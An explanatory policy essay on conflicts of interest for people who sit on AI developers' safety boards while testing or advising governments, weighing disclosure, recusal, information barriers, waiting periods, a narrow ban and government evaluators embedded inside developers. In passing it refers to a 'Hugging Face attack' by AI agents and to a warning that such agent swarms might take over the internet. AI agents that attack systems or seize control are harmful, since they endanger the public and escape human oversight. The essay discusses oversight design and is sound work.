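The EPA had a weaker argument for its ban than a government would have in the AI case. A grant pays a scientist to do research and doesn't normally oblige them to look after anyone's interests. A director of the OpenAI Foundation owes it loyalty and may have to keep its secrets from the government.

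### The Clayton Act's ban on shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 US antitrust law, bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size. The ban applies without proof that the person passed on secrets or helped the companies fix prices. In 2009 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board as Google moved into phones and regulators looked into the overlap.

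The Act has exceptions for companies that hardly compete, for example where the competing sales are less than 2% of one company's total. If two companies become competitors after someone has joined both boards, that person generally has a year to leave one of them.

The Act doesn't cover someone who holds both a seat at OpenAI and a post at CAISI, because CAISI is a government body and doesn't compete with any company. But a government tester could carry one company's plans to another, as a shared director can. A member of OpenAI's committee who tested Anthropic's unreleased models for CAISI would learn a lot about a competitor without joining its board.

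The ban on shared directors does little harm because a big company can choose from thousands of possible directors, so Apple could manage without Schmidt. CAISI would find it much harder to replace someone who had run its tests of frontier models.

### What happened when Congress limited waivers

Congress passed a measure milder than a ban for the Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees in 2007. It required the agency to grant fewer waivers to members with financial conflicts, lowering the permitted rate each year until it was a quarter below the 2007 level in 2012.

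FDA officials complained that conflict rules were making it hard to fill vacancies. But the agency granted fewer waivers than the law allowed, so the legal limit on waivers, which Congress dropped in 2012, probably didn't cause most of the vacancies. The FDA had tightened its own guidance in 2008, generally excluding people with more than $50,000 in relevant financial interests. That seems a more likely cause, along with paperwork that can put off even people who have no conflict.

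Vacancies are a poor measure of lost expertise, because a committee can fill a cardiologist's seat with someone who has no ties to industry but much less experience. But members tied only to a drug's sponsor were more likely to vote for the drug, so the FDA may have been better off without some of the advice it lost.

A limit on waivers would probably do more harm at an AI testing centre than on a drug committee, which has a dozen or so members and can usually cope without one of them. A small agency might have only one person who understands a particular test.

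### Five ways to handle the conflict

A government that doesn't want to ban dual roles has four other main options. The table compares these with a ban for someone who sits on a developer's safety board and advises a government.

| Measure | Conflict it removes | Conflict it leaves | Expertise lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | None directly, but others can discount the advice | Both sets of duties and any bias | Very little |
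| Recusal | Influence over the government decisions it names | Bias in general advice, and knowledge carried into the company's meetings | The person's help with those decisions |
| Barriers on confidential information | Much of the risk that secrets will pass between the two bodies | Loyalty to the company, and whatever the person already knows | Advice that depends on the secrets |
| Resignation and a waiting period | Most current duties to the company, and access to new secrets | Friendships, old opinions, lasting promises of confidentiality and hopes of returning | All of the person's government work during the wait |
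| A ban on holding both posts | Simultaneous duties, for the posts it covers | Sympathies, past jobs and any tie it doesn't mention | Everything the person would have done in the post they give up |

Disclosure takes so little effort that it is hard to argue against, but it only helps if somebody can act on it. Officials who know about an adviser's board seat can ask a second expert to check the advice, but only if the agency has one.

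Barriers on confidential information work best between different people. A law firm can stop the lawyers on one case from opening the files of another, but nobody can make a person forget in one role what they read in the other. A barrier for a dual role therefore has to control what information reaches the person. CAISI could withhold other developers' test results from an adviser who sits on OpenAI's committee, and the committee could ask that member to leave while it discussed its dealings with CAISI.

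Strict barriers can also discourage useful conversations, especially if people aren't sure where the limits are. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's Safety and Security Committee that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts as they had before. OpenAI defended its decision, alleging a breach of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Whoever was right, a company that wants information barriers should put in writing exactly what its people may discuss with outsiders.

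A waiting period would deprive government of expert advice while AI is changing quickly. Worried by the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. A one-year wait would keep an expert out of government for that whole period. A shorter wait, or one that covered only the person's former company, would do less harm.

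### What a broad recusal costs

Christiano's promise to stay out of all model evaluations, including those of models from OpenAI's competitors, is unusually broad. If CAISI tested 20 models in a year and five were OpenAI's, a recusal from OpenAI matters alone would let him help with the other 15, while the recusal he promised keeps him out of all 20.

In return for losing one evaluator, CAISI may keep its access to developers' unreleased models. Its testing agreements with developers are voluntary, and a company might stop sharing those models if it thought an OpenAI director would study the results. The tests are also easier to trust, because nobody has to wonder whether a director of one company was too generous to its model or too hard on a competitor's.

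Because a recusal this broad already keeps the adviser out of every evaluation, a ban would deprive the government only of the remaining work, such as general advice on standards and ways to reduce risk. If the adviser chose to keep the government post, the government would gain someone who could work on every evaluation. Christiano made that choice in 2024, when he left Anthropic's trust, though he might well have chosen differently in September 2026.

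### A narrow ban

A law could ban the most worrying combination and leave the rest to disclosure and recusal. In plain words, it might read as follows.

1. Nobody may sit on a body that can approve, delay or stop the release of a frontier developer's models while doing restricted work for a government.
2. Restricted work means testing frontier models, helping to decide what the government does about a particular model, or seeing a developer's confidential test results.
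3. The ban covers boards, committees and trusts, whether they belong to the developer or to an organisation that controls it. It covers unpaid members too.
4. It does not cover safety boards that can only advise, or general advice to a government.
5. In an emergency, the head of the government agency may allow an exception for up to 30 days, and must publish the reasons.
6. A person who comes to hold both roles has 30 days to choose between them and does not automatically lose either.

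The third rule includes organisations that control a developer because OpenAI's committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the company that builds the models. Without those words, the ban might not cover the case that prompted it. The last rule allows some time to choose, as the Clayton Act does, and avoids the automatic forfeiture that could deprive a government of its own expert.

The ban is much narrower than section 15 of Canada's Conflict of Interest Act, which bars senior officials from nearly all company directorships. Four examples show where it would apply.

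A voting member of a developer's safety committee who also evaluates models for a government would have to give up one of the two roles. The ban exists to prevent this combination. But a member who had given up all evaluations, as Christiano promised to do, could keep both posts as long as the government role involved no confidential test results and no decisions about particular models. For someone in Christiano's position, the ban would mostly make a voluntary promise legally binding.

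An unpaid academic could usually sit on both a safety committee and a government panel, because most panels give only general advice. But if the panel asked the academic to test a model, as the European Commission can ask members of its scientific panel to do, the academic would have to refuse or leave the safety committee. The lack of pay makes no difference, since an unpaid director owes a company or charity the same loyalty as a paid one. If the safety committee could only advise, this ban would allow the academic to accept the work, although the panel's own rules might still forbid it.

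A chief executive could stay on an industry panel that only passes on the industry's views, because its members would have no role in testing a competitor's model. If officials began showing the panel confidential test results, members who sit on frontier developers' boards would have to leave.

A ban on dual mandates would not cover a funder's employee on an expert panel, because the employee has no seat on a safety board. Disclosure and pooled funding suit this case better. In the United States, section 208 might still apply if the funder owned shares in a developer. A ban that covered everyone whose employer had once funded AI research would exclude many academics, much as the EPA's ban did.

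The draft also leaves out the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust if their only power is to choose directors. A legislature could add bodies that appoint a majority of a developer's board, but this would restrict people who may never see test results.

### Evaluators inside the developers

A government might want a safety board member as an adviser partly because the member knows what happens inside the company. The government could learn much of this by putting its own people there.

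In September Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, who would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. He cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The other proposals include compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, even those that a company uses only internally, according to the summary in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

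The September essay describes the evaluators as third parties such as METR. A stricter version, closer to the bank supervisors, would use evaluators who answered only to the government. They would owe the company no loyalty, so they could report a dangerous test result that a director would have to keep secret. They couldn't vote on a release as a director can, but under Amodei's proposal the government could block the release itself.

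Access during training also matters because some dangers appear long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models for developers and hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but its argument about timing is good.

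Anthropic and OpenAI have both started voluntary versions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised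 in September.

Others doubt that private evaluators can do this job. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that accountants generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

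Government evaluators would have enough authority if a law gave them the right to enter AI companies and stay there. Social ties might still influence them, because many would come from the same small field as the people they were checking and would spend their days among them. The government could move evaluators between companies every year or so, but they would then know less about each company's systems.

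Private evaluators can also recreate the overlap they are supposed to replace. Marius Hobbhahn sits on the EU's scientific panel and runs Apollo, which now has an agreement to work inside OpenAI. The draft ban would not cover him, because Apollo can't stop a release. But if the Commission asked him to assess an OpenAI model that his staff had examined, he would have an obvious reason to agree with them.

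Money is another obstacle. Putting a government team the size of Apollo's at each of five developers would take 30 people in total. At an assumed $300,000 each for pay and other costs, they would cost $9 million a year, or 90% of CAISI's reported $10 million budget.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar point about a proposed framework that would require CAISI to test every frontier model before release. It thought that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors. But the framework would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so an understaffed agency could end up with very little influence.

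### Separation or scarce experts?

People who want stricter separation often begin with the companies' incentives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs quoted by Stanton, wants more "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Amodei partly agrees, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

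People with this view would probably consider a ban on dual roles too small a step. It would stop one person from holding both posts, but the government could still depend on whatever information a developer chose to share.

Opponents of a ban worry that it would exclude needed experts. The EPA's opponents argued that a rule against conflicts of interest had excluded leading scientists, and FDA officials made a similar argument about their vacancies. In AI, Korbak and colleagues warned that safety staff need to work closely with outside experts because they see risks first. That is a good argument for contact between companies and outsiders, but it doesn't show that one person needs to hold both a company post and a government post.

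The disagreement is largely about how easily a government could replace the people it excluded. Replacements who can test models are probably easier to find than they first appear. METR, Apollo and SecureBio, another outside evaluator working with Anthropic, all employ people who assess frontier models but don't sit on a developer's board. Far fewer people have also seen how a developer decides whether to release a model, so a government that wanted their advice would lose more by banning them.

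A government may also be short of experts for reasons other than conflict rules. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, and neither departure had an obvious connection to a seat on a company's board.
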